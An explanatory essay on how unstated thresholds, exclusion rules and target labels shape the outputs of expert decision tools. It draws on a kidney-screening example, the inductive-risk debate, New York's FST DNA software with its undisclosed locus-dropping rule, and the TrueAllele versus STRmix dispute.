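# Unstated categories and thresholds in AI tools used by experts, and how to make them inspectable

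## How a score becomes a label, and where unstated choices enter

Experts in medicine, policing, forensic science and law now use software that sorts evidence for them. One program marks a mammogram for a second look, and another returns a photograph from a police database as a possible match. Most such tools first compute a number, called a score, from the evidence about a case. They then compare the score with a threshold, the value at which the tool's label or action changes, and show the expert a word, a colour or an alert.

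Before an expert uses the tool, the people who built it have decided what the model should predict, which evidence it should ignore and where the threshold should lie. An implicit choice is a category, threshold or rule that shapes a tool's output but that nobody has openly asked the people answerable for the tool's effects to approve. Such a choice may be sensible, and it may be documented. For example, a threshold on page 40 of a vendor's technical guide is still implicit if the hospital's medical director never decided on it.

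### One patient and five places to choose

In an invented example, a tool searches a 58-year-old man's routine blood results for early kidney disease. His record holds four readings of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The last reading is more than double each of the others. The software drops any reading more than double the one before it, on the assumption that a laboratory error is the most likely cause. The model therefore computes a score of 0.14 from three readings, instead of 0.31 from all four. Because 0.14 is below the threshold of 0.20, the doctor's screen shows only "low risk" in green.

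The tool removed the fourth reading under an exclusion rule, which leaves part of the evidence out of the calculation. In this case, the rule determined the result. The doctor is unlikely to discover it because the screen doesn't show that a reading was left out.

The threshold is a more familiar choice. If it had been 0.10, the same three readings would have set off an alert. Somebody also chose the number of labels. With a third label, "repeat the test", for scores between 0.10 and 0.20, the man would have come back in a month. The names matter too, because calling a result "low risk" instead of "no alert" makes a report on the software read like a finding about the patient.

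Before a model can produce a score, developers train it to predict a recorded outcome, called the target label. The developers of a kidney tool would like to know which past patients had kidney disease, but they have only diagnosis codes, and a patient whom nobody tested has no code. The model therefore learns to predict who receives a diagnosis. Death certificates show how far records can differ from the truth. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) report that doctors have favourite categories for causes of death, that these vary by region, and that the recorded code often disagrees with the autopsy in the rare cases where anyone performs one. Where certificates are public, doctors can tactfully record syphilis as heart failure or a suicide as a stroke, and a model trained on those certificates would learn to reproduce these substitutions.

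Software defaults are the last source of unstated choices, since a developer who never thinks about a threshold still ships one. The documentation of scikit-learn, an open-source machine-learning library, gives the default threshold for a two-class model as a probability of 0.5 (or 0.0 on another kind of score) and warns that this is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) had already pointed out that standard learning methods implicitly decide at 0.5 because they aim to get as many cases right as possible. Although 0.5 is the midpoint, it is not a neutral choice, as a count of the errors shows.

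### What a threshold trades away

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags (in face searching, the true positive identification rate). The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The table compares two thresholds on the same score, and B is the higher one.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
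|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 198 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 26.1% |

Moving from A to B misses 20 more true cases and avoids 792 false alarms, or 39.6 false alarms for each additional missed case. Whoever picks B therefore treats one missed case as less bad than about 40 false alarms. A manager can pick B to cut the workload without considering this tradeoff.

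A single accuracy figure doesn't help. B classifies 97.7% of people correctly and A 90%, but a tool that flagged nobody would reach 99%. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that on data this imbalanced, calling everyone healthy is often the right policy if the goal is accuracy and the population stays the same. The policy looks absurd only because a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, and accuracy counts the two errors equally.

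The positive predictive value tells an expert how likely a flag is to be right. It is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 90 out of 1,080 under A and 70 out of 268 under B, and it depends heavily on how common the illness is. If the same tool is used in a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, threshold A finds 900 cases and raises 900 false alarms, so half its flags are right. The trade-off between the thresholds changes too. Moving from A to B in the clinic misses 200 more cases and avoids 720 false alarms, or 3.6 for each additional missed case. Choosing B therefore implies a very different view of how much a missed case matters relative to a false alarm, even though the software is unchanged.

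The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting odds. A flag under B is 35 times more probable if the person is ill than if they are healthy (70% divided by 2%). The odds of illness before the test were 1 to 99, and multiplying by 35 gives 35 to 99, which is the 26.1% probability in the table. Readers who take "35 times more probable" to mean odds of 35 to 1 that the person is ill have left out the starting odds.

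So far the score has only ranked people. If it is well calibrated, it is also a probability, so one in ten of the people given a score of 0.1 are ill. Calibration means this match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and also the adjustment of a score to achieve it. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayesian classifiers, simple models that treat each item of evidence as independent. They tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. A tool also loses its calibration when it is used on a different population. By Elkan's formula for a changed base rate, a probability of 0.10 that was correct where 1% of people are ill should become 0.55 where 10% are, if nothing else about the ill and the healthy differs.

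Given a calibrated probability p, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Flagging a person carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the person may be healthy. Staying silent carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal when p reaches

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that point flagging is cheaper. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, t = 0.5, and that equality is what a developer accepts by leaving the default alone. The formula also agrees with the table. At 39.6 false alarms to one miss it gives a threshold of about 0.025, and of the 812 people whom A flags and B does not, 20 are ill, which is again about 2.5%.

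Ling and Sheng derive the formula by assuming that correct answers cost nothing, that each kind of error costs the same in every case, and that the probabilities are accurate. The first assumption does little harm, because subtracting the cost of the right answer from the cost of the wrong one leaves the decisions unchanged. The second is much harder to defend. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole sum when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 34%, but a $1,000 payment at just under 4%. Patients differ at least as much as card payments do, and Elkan's costs include wasted time and the severity of an illness as well as money.

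A developer can also build the same judgement about how bad each kind of error is into the training data, by leaving the threshold at 0.5 and removing some of the healthy examples. In theory, keeping every ill patient and one healthy patient in nine has the same effect as a threshold of 0.1. Elkan, who proved the general rule, found that this rebalancing has little effect on the models that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommended training on the data as they stand and computing the decisions explicitly afterwards. That also makes the tool easier to inspect, because after rebalancing the settings file shows a threshold of 0.5, while the judgement that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm is in a script that prepared the data.

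### Whether the decision can be left to someone else

Data about kidneys, however plentiful, cannot supply the ratio of costs that the formula needs. Philosophers of science argued over this point in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want far more support for the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work, whether they notice or not. Rudner thought it worse not to notice, because making such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly"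 leaves part of scientific method out of control. Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term philosophers still use.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. Whether that is probable enough to accept the batch as safe depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis does not specify. The evidence might justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis therefore creates a needless conflict between the physician and the veterinarian, and applying the strictest standard to every use gives the wrong answer for the monkey. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist either report the probability and let the physician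 and veterinarian each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He acknowledged that his position presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

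*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raised a different objection, which applies more directly to software. It argued that scientists run inductive risks long before they have a result to report, when they choose a method or describe their data, and that the people who later use the result never learn of those risks. Some of these choices aren't deliberate. Researchers mostly take their significance level from the tradition of their field or, in Douglas's words, from "the choice of a computer statistical package".

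Her most telling example is a study of rats that received dioxins for two years, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators later used to set limits for these pollutants. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour counts changed each time. By 1990 there were new categories intended to make classification clearer, but the seven pathologists on the panel disagreed about how to apply them and settled the slides by majority vote. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls malignant rather than harmless, the more dangerous dioxins look. Hiding the doses from the panel would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses had left visible liver damage. The 1990 count led the state of Maine to relax its limit.

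A regulator given a probability computed from those counts could have chosen the threshold, as Jeffrey wanted, but the probability would still have depended on how the pathologists classified borderline cases. Douglas added that scientists have authority, so others act on what they affirm and suffer if it is wrong, and that scientists cannot disclaim the foreseeable results of their errors because someone else made the final decision. Philosophers still dispute how much of Rudner's argument survives. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to fault the argument, but rebuilds Rudner's conclusion partly on the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policy makers.

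Jeffrey's reply does not apply to an AI tool that shows only labels, because showing a label already means accepting or rejecting the hypothesis for every reader. The doctor in the kidney example sees the same green "low risk" for a patient who could easily have another blood test and for one who would find it a burden. If the tool showed a calibrated 0.14, she could weigh it against her own view of how bad each kind of error would be. Jeffrey's reply would then hold for the threshold, but not for the exclusion rule or the target label, because the 0.14 already leaves out the fourth reading and predicts diagnosis codes. With an uncalibrated score, she could see how far it falls below the threshold but could not put it into the cost formula.

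Labels are still useful in practice. A doctor with two hundred results to read in a morning will not weigh the consequences afresh for each one, and a threshold spares her that work. Jeffrey's other option, a separate decision for each use, suits her better. The people responsible for the results at a hospital choose the threshold for its patients, and the doctor can find out what they chose and why.

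### How categories drop out of sight

When nobody makes such a decision, it is usually because nobody notices the choice, and seldom because someone has kept it secret. Bowker and Star describe categories and standards as "ordinarily invisible", and say that they become visible mainly when they break down or when people fight over them. Once a classification is built into forms, software and habits, its users stop seeing it, but it still affects what they do as much as before.

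Bowker and Star give an example from international health statistics. To count births and deaths, a committee had to decide when life begins, and it worked with a newborn's weight and the number of breaths it attempts. Priests, feminists and medical ethicists have disputed the question for decades. The form does not resolve it, but a clerk filling in the form has no occasion to raise it. Experts can also keep using categories they distrust. Bowker and Star cite research on psychiatrists who used the terms of the standard diagnostic manual with one another and with their accounting departments, though they often did not believe in its categories.

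Bowker and Star regard black boxes as necessary, but they ask for classifications that keep visible traces of how people made them, so that users can reopen a choice when circumstances change. They also give a reason to be selective about how much to show. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations on a certificate. A complete guide for the doctors who filled in the certificates would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and most of those doctors already found the task boring and of little clinical importance. If a vendor published every setting of the kidney tool, its users would face much the same problem, and the rule about doubled readings would be hard to find among the other settings.

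## An undisclosed rule in New York's DNA software

The kidney tool in the invented example dropped a blood reading without telling the doctor. From 2011 to the end of 2016, the crime laboratory of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used DNA software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), that had a similar undisclosed rule for excluding data. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017), the laboratory used FST on evidence from about 1,350 cases. About 50 jurisdictions, some as far away as Montana and Texas, sent samples to the laboratory.

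### From a DNA mixture to a phrase in court

DNA swabbed from a gun often comes from more than one person. The laboratory looked at 15 positions on the genome, called loci. At each locus a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats, called an allele, varies between people. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent, so three people can leave up to six alleles at a single locus, and the analyst often can't tell which belong together. Small or damaged samples make this harder, because an allele may fail to show up in the test (drop-out) or a stray fragment may add an extra one (drop-in).

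Analysts once reported only that a suspect "could not be excluded" from such a mixture. *People v. Thompson* (2019), a New York trial court opinion, recounts how scientific bodies came to demand numbers instead. FST supplied a likelihood ratio comparing the explanation that the suspect and one or two unknown people left the mixture with the explanation that only unknown people did. The program computed a ratio for each locus and multiplied the ratios together. It did this once for each of four reference populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), using that population's allele frequencies, and the laboratory reported the lowest result.

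The laboratory then described the ratio in words. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) gives the laboratory's scale. A ratio from 1 to 10 is "limited" support for the suspect having contributed, 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "strong" and anything higher is "very strong". Below 1, the same words describe support for the suspect not having contributed.

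This verbal scale adds a second set of thresholds to whatever the program does to calculate the ratio. A small change near a threshold can alter the wording a jury hears, but every ratio above 1,000 gets the same wording. In *People v. Thompson*, prosecutors planned to present ratios of 21,800, 52.4 million and 172 million against three defendants in separate gun cases. The analysts would have called all three "very strong support", although the last is almost 8,000 times the first.

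### Approval, withdrawal and return

The laboratory's employees invented FST, and outside consultants programmed it. The laboratory needed approval from the New York State Commission on Forensic Science to use it on criminal cases. The laboratory tested FST on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA, made from blood, cheek swabs and handled objects such as pens. It knew who had contributed to each mixture, so it could check FST's results. It also compared the mixtures with the profiles of 1,246 people who had not contributed to them.

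The commission's DNA Subcommittee voted unanimously in 2010 to recommend FST. ProPublica reported that the subcommittee's members did not have access to the program's source code. The commission approved FST that December, according to *Probabilistic Genotyping* (O'Connor, 2014), a talk by one of the laboratory's scientists.

The laboratory began using FST on cases in April 2011 and took it offline almost at once. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, explained in an affidavit six years later that he and his colleagues had found a problem with the program's mathematics that could skew a result, so they withdrew FST and had parts of it re-coded. Matthews and colleagues date its return to June 2011, while ProPublica, describing the affidavit, reports that casework resumed in July. The laboratory did not inform the commission of the change or repeat the full validation study.

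The laboratory instead ran a smaller "performance check", which compared the old and new likelihood ratios for 12 samples, as Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. In two of the samples, the new version left out one locus. The laboratory added four samples to the check in 2013, and none lost a locus. The check could show that the program now discarded evidence, but 12 samples were far too few to show how often, or in whose favour.

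### How the program chose what to leave out

The re-coded program contained a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each locus, it works as follows:

1. It lists every allele that appeared there in any test of the evidence. (The laboratory could test the same sample up to three times.)
2. It adds up how common those alleles are in each of the four reference populations.
3. If the sum reaches 97% in any one population, it deletes the locus from the evidence, from the suspect's profile and from the profiles of any known contributors.

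The program then multiplies the ratios for the remaining loci. The function has removed one locus from all four calculations, so choosing the lowest of the four final results cannot restore it.

In any population, the frequencies of all the alleles at a locus should add up to 1. FST's sums could exceed 1, and Matthews and colleagues list several possible reasons, including stray alleles and the minimum frequency that the program assigns to rare ones. This may have mattered because O'Connor's worked formulas include a term for "any other allele", which covers people whose alleles are absent from the evidence because they dropped out. The frequency of those other alleles is 1 minus the sum of the observed ones. If the observed alleles sum to 1.02, the result is −0.02, and the formula would use a negative probability. That would fit Lien's description of a mathematical problem, and Matthews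 and colleagues also think the function was a workaround. However, the function also deletes loci with sums between 0.97 and 1, where the remainder is still a valid number.

In a hypothetical case, five alleles appear at one locus, and their frequencies add up to 0.98 in one reference population and 0.93 in another. Most people carry no other alleles at this locus, so finding a suspect's alleles in the mixture may be only weak evidence against him. But about 4% of the first population and 14% of the second carry at least one other allele. If the suspect does, the prosecution has to assume that this allele dropped out. If that is improbable, the locus favours the defence, but the function still deletes it because the frequencies add up to 0.98 in the first population.

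If this locus has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and the other 14 loci together give 40, the full product is 40 × 0.05 = 2, or "limited support". With the locus deleted, the laboratory reports 40, or "moderate support". The rule can also help a suspect. If the deleted locus had a ratio of 5, the full product would be 200, or "strong support", but the laboratory would still report 40, or "moderate support". FST's output did not show that a locus was missing, so the analyst, the lawyers and the jury could not have distinguished the two cases.

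Rules for leaving out loci are common in forensic laboratories, and many are open policy. *DNAmix 2021*, a survey of how laboratories handle DNA mixtures, included 28 laboratories that did not use programs like FST, and about half of these dropped a locus entirely when analysts could not tell its peaks apart. An analyst who applies such a policy by hand knows which locus she has dropped and can answer questions about it in court. FST's reports did not show analysts at the New York laboratory which loci the program had dropped. Richard Torres, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, wrote that these analysts testified to FST's results but could not explain how the program had reached them.

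O'Connor's slides describe in detail how FST handles a locus, including every drop-out and drop-in term, but do not mention that the program may discard a locus. Clarkson University researchers later tested FST, and their project page, *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, describes the discarding function as contrary to the method that the laboratory had set out in testimony, in journals and at conferences.

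### Five years of requests to see the code

Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for the source code. The laboratory said the code was proprietary and refused, even when the lawyers offered to review it under a protective order that would have barred them from sharing it. According to Torres, state judges would not compel the laboratory to hand it over.

His colleague Clinton Hughes therefore wrote an open-source program, reQBT, to perform the calculations that FST was supposed to perform. College interns trained in mathematics and computer science helped him. The team ran reQBT on the laboratory's validation mixtures. The laboratory had handed over that data on paper in 2012, after litigation in another case, and the defence team had scanned and partly transcribed it. The two programs agreed in many cases, but when they didn't, Hughes's team kept searching its own code for a mistake that would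 explain the difference.

Justice Mark Dwyer excluded FST evidence in 2015 because he found no consensus among scientists that its methods were sound. In his later opinion in *People v. Thompson*, he called outsiders' continuing inability to test the program a "huge obstacle" to showing such a consensus. But he acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of New York trial judges who had considered the question disagreed with him and admitted the evidence.

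The breakthrough came in a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson. FST had calculated a likelihood ratio of 156 for DNA on one gun and 66 million for DNA on the other. ProPublica described the first as "156 times more likely than not" to contain his DNA, which ignores the odds before the DNA evidence was considered. A missing locus could matter more for the lower ratio. If FST had deleted a locus with a ratio of 0.05 from each calculation, including it would have lowered the results to 7.8 and 3.3 million. The first would have fallen from "strong" to "limited" support, while the second would have stayed "very strong".

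In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the source code was relevant and could be used at a hearing on the scientific evidence, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* (2017). She was the first judge to order the laboratory to give the code to the defence. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, read the code and found the function. But Caproni's protective order barred him from disclosing the details, so lawyers in other FST cases could learn only that he had found serious problems.

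Johnson pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 28 months. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. The laboratory did not oppose this, although earlier that year it had refused ProPublica's public-records request for the code, citing the security of its computer systems. ProPublica published the code. By then the laboratory had replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program, a change it attributed to changing FBI standards.

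### The same mixtures with the rule on and off

Adams's review showed that the function could discard evidence that helped a defendant, but not how often that happened. To find out, Matthews, Adams and their colleagues used the published code to run the laboratory's validation mixtures through FST with and without the function, and compared the results.

The function removed at least one locus from 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 23.7%. These were the laboratory's own test samples, so it could have discovered this in 2011 by repeating its validation study. To measure the effect on the likelihood ratios, the researchers made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their known contributors. They also compared each of 40 mixtures that lost a locus with 700 people who had not contributed, making another 28,000 comparisons. The table shows counts of the results from the paper's appendix, using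 the lowest of the four ratios, as the laboratory did in its reports.

| | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, rule off | 255 | 23 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, rule on | 257 | 23 |
| Verbal label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Verbal label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |

For true contributors, the rule made FST slightly worse. It moved twice as many labels in the wrong direction as in the right one, and three people correctly linked to a mixture without the rule were no longer linked with it. The 255 errors with the rule off matter more for judging FST as a whole, because the program's results were evidence against about a fifth of the true contributors whether or not it dropped loci.

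The label counts don't show a general tendency towards false inclusion. The rule created five false inclusions and removed five others according to the appendix table, or four according to the paper's text. More labels moved towards exclusion than towards inclusion, although 42 of those 73 changes were only from "strong" to "very strong" support for exclusion, which would hardly matter to a defendant. But Matthews and colleagues conclude that the rule skewed results towards false inclusion for people whose DNA was not in the sample, and The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that the code review had revealed a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

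The researchers also found a higher false inclusion rate (0.08%) than the original validation study did (0.03%). The difference probably comes from their choice of mixtures. The rule can't explain it, because the rate was also 0.08% with the rule off.

The strength of the false inclusions better supports their concern. Five of the 23 carried a label of "moderate" support or higher with the rule off, and nine did with it on. They also saw a skew towards inclusion in their charts, which plot all four ratios for each comparison and not only the lowest. Nine cases in 28,000 is few, but the rule's effect was concentrated where the evidence was weak. Most non-contributors were so clearly excluded that losing a locus made no difference. Of the 294 comparisons in which at least one version gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, the rule changed the label in 39%.

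Later simulations also found that dropping a locus could help or hurt a suspect. Researchers built a near clone of FST's model and applied it to three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus. They asked whether dropping the locus was "conservative", which Matthews and colleagues define as more favourable to the defendant than the best estimate. On average, it was conservative for loci with six alleles but not for loci with five. Dropping the locus usually helped suspects with rare alleles and often hurt those with common ones. A rare allele shared by the suspect and the mixture is strong evidence against him, so he benefits if the program ignores it. Dropping a locus can therefore hurt a particular defendant even where it is conservative on average.

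### Whether the commission should have been told

In his affidavit, Lien wrote that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to go to the commission. The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as matters of style, and its general counsel told Judge Caproni that it would continue to defend FST.

Several official bodies sided with the laboratory. Suarez and Elson (2021) list them in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, a prosecution filing in a New Jersey case about TrueAllele, another DNA program. After defence lawyers complained to New York's inspector general in 2017, the DNA Subcommittee reported finding no merit in the allegations about the laboratory's scientific processes, and the inspector general declined to investigate. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to admit FST evidence.

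Lien's claim is defensible if "methodology" means the formula for a single locus, but much harder to defend if it includes which loci the program multiplies together. The commission had approved a program that used all 15 loci, and the new version used fewer in almost a quarter of the mixtures on which that approval rested. The subcommittee's later response suggests that it might well have accepted the rule in 2011. But the decision was the commission's, and it could have required the laboratory to state in each report which loci FST had dropped. That would have taken very little work and would have let defence experts recalculate the result.

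### Reading the code or testing the program

Suarez and Elson use FST to argue that courts do not need to order the release of source code. They quote a 2020 article by John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, and colleagues, who called the function a "minor and largely innocuous routine" that was rediscovered through testing and then confirmed in the code. Buckleton and his colleagues considered this order normal and knew of no documented case in which someone had first found a coding error by reading code. The prosecutors also cite the DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which advised in 2016 that examining source code is not a useful way to establish facts in court, because a rigorous validation study should reveal any errors.

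What the function does is undisputed. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same threshold of 0.97 and the same test against four populations. Torres's account also supports part of the argument for testing, since reQBT disagreed with FST before any defence expert had read the code. But that test could not show which program was wrong, and while the code was secret, the Legal Aid team suspected its own program. Adams's review settled the question by identifying the exact rule.

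The original validation study could not have found the function because the laboratory added it afterwards. The society's advice works only if a laboratory uses the version it validated. A second full study in 2011 would have shown the laboratory that the function was dropping loci, but defendants would still have depended on the laboratory to tell them.

Adams could tell from the code what the function did, but measuring its effect took thousands of comparisons with the function on and off. The researchers could switch it off only because they had the code. A vendor that wanted to keep its code secret could give outside testers a version with such a switch, but it would have to tell them the rule existed. Clarkson University has published the results and instructions for setting up FST so that others can repeat the test.

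The comparison covers only this one function. Matthews and colleagues disabled it in a later version of FST to imitate the program the commission had approved, whose code the laboratory had not released. If the 2011 re-coding changed anything else, the comparison would not reveal it. Torres thought the change the laboratory eventually admitted might not be the one Adams found.

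## Two DNA programs that weighed the same evidence differently

In a federal drug case in California, experts used two competing programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, which had replaced FST in New York, to analyse DNA from the outside of the same plastic bag. Thompson (2023) compared the results in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. The likelihood ratio in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the DNA was 24 with STRmix. With TrueAllele, it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

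Both results supported the defendant and differed only in strength, but that difference could have mattered. If a juror had thought it 90% probable from other evidence that the defendant's DNA was on the bag, a ratio of 24 would have lowered the probability to 27%, while a ratio of 1.2 million would have lowered it to about 1 in 130,000. On the New York laboratory's verbal scale, 24 counts as "moderate" support and 1.2 million as "very strong".

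No juror saw either number. The defendant had asked for the DNA tests, and the prosecution tried to exclude the results at a Daubert hearing, where a federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury. The judge never ruled on whether to admit them. According to *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024), the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the court accepted the defendant's plea in March 2023.

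Several of the people who have written about the case had an interest in it. Thompson advised the prosecution, although he writes in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) that he neither testified nor prepared a report. Mark Perlin invented TrueAllele and owns Cybergenetics, the company that sells it. John Buckleton of STRmix is one of the four scientists who replied to Thompson in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023).

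### Which peaks enter the calculation

A laboratory instrument sorts the DNA fragments in a sample by length and draws a chart of peaks. Each allele should produce a peak, and the peak's height, in relative fluorescence units (rfu), indicates roughly how much of that DNA was present. Background noise and faults in the copying process also produce peaks, so laboratories set an analytical threshold, the height below which they treat a peak as noise. Real peaks are far above the threshold when a sample contains plenty of DNA, but when it contains only a few cells, some are as low as the noise, and any threshold either discards real alleles or accepts false ones.

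The laboratory that ran STRmix used a threshold of 40 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues explain that laboratories deliberately set the threshold well above the noise, knowing that many of the peaks below it may be real. They think the harm from accepting one false peak usually far outweighs the benefit of a little extra information. They prefer to rely on STRmix's ability to allow for the possibility that a real allele has dropped out.

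TrueAllele instead uses the low peaks and includes the noise in its statistical model. Perlin and colleagues count 210 peaks in its calculation, ten at each of 21 loci. STRmix used 24 peaks at 14 loci and none at the other seven. If the mixture came from two people, they could have left at most 84 alleles at 21 loci, so at least 126 of TrueAllele's peaks were noise or artefacts. The program's advantage depends on how well it distinguishes those peaks from alleles.

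Both sets of critics reran STRmix with lower thresholds. The table combines their results with those from the case.

| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of non-contribution | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, 40 rfu | 24 | 24 | The case |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | About 35 | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
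| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| TrueAllele | 210 | 1.2 to 16.7 million | The case |

Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 rfu added 11 peaks, four that matched the defendant and seven that did not. It also made the second contributor much easier to see, because four loci now had too many peaks for a single person, up from one. At 25 rfu, two loci supplied much of the evidence that the defendant was not a contributor, with ratios of about 45 and 32. Both had peaks from a second person that did not match him. Multiplied together, these two ratios alone give almost 1,500.

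Perlin and colleagues conclude that the difference in data explains the difference in results, and that "more data yielded more information". Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Lowering STRmix's threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks but weakened its result by a factor of six. At 20 rfu, STRmix gave a stronger result than any that TrueAllele reported, and even at 10 rfu it used only a quarter as many peaks as TrueAllele. The two programs' results came much closer together, but their data still differed. The 25 rfu result also needs some caution, because Kalafut and colleagues used generic settings and did not consider their analysis good enough for casework.

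### Different inputs from the same bag

Kalafut and colleagues argue that the disagreement was to be expected because the programs received different inputs. They think this undermines the central theme of Thompson's article.

They are right that the two ratios don't contradict each other. A ratio of 24 could be a fair summary of 24 tall peaks, and 1.2 million a fair summary of the whole chart. But a court wants to know what the DNA on the bag shows about the defendant. Both programs began with that DNA, and applying a threshold was one of the steps that turned it into each program's input. Pointing to the different inputs therefore identifies the choice that made the results differ, but doesn't show which choice was better. Kalafut and colleagues accept that the closer agreement at a lower threshold doesn't show that the new values are correct.

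They also object to Thompson's description of the 40 rfu threshold as the analyst's decision. The analyst followed a standard procedure, and the laboratory had chosen the threshold earlier, when it validated the instrument. They add that laboratories usually validate instruments separately from DNA interpretation programs. A laboratory can therefore approve 40 rfu for an instrument without anyone deciding whether it suits a program whose result may change a thousandfold when the threshold changes.

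### Other assumptions behind the two numbers

Thompson went through the results locus by locus and found several other causes of the disagreement. The programs differed in their modelling methods and parameters, and in their estimates of how much of the DNA came from each contributor. These estimates affect which peaks a program attributes to the same person. Perlin and colleagues reply that 1.7 peaks per locus gave STRmix too little data to estimate each contributor's share, and that Thompson examined only a few unrepresentative loci.

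Thompson also criticised TrueAllele for using an "ad hoc" procedure to assign likelihood ratios at some loci. Perlin and colleagues describe this as a minimum value, which they derived from a validation study of what happens when one or two alleles drop out. The minimum limits how strongly a single locus can count against a person having contributed DNA. It may well be sensible, but it is another rule that affects the final number.

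The dispute was partly about what the programs' intermediate figures mean. For each possible pair of alleles, STRmix reports a weight that reflects how probable the data would be if a contributor had that pair, whereas TrueAllele reports how probable the pair is given the data. Both replies say that Thompson should not have compared these figures directly. Perlin and colleagues add that he spent much of his discussion explaining why TrueAllele gave two pairs a probability of zero, when it had given them 0.00022 and 0.00018.

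The number of contributors had as large an effect as the threshold. The analyst ran STRmix for two people because he saw no evidence of a third, and Thompson recommended repeating the analysis with three. Kalafut and colleagues obtained the raw data, looked at peaks down to 10 rfu and still saw no sign of a third person, although they could not rule one out. When they ran STRmix for three people at 10 rfu, the ratio in favour of non-contribution was only 4, whereas Perlin and colleagues had obtained 4.8 million at the same threshold. With three contributors, two other people can account for the peaks that don't match the defendant, while his own DNA may have been too faint to detect.

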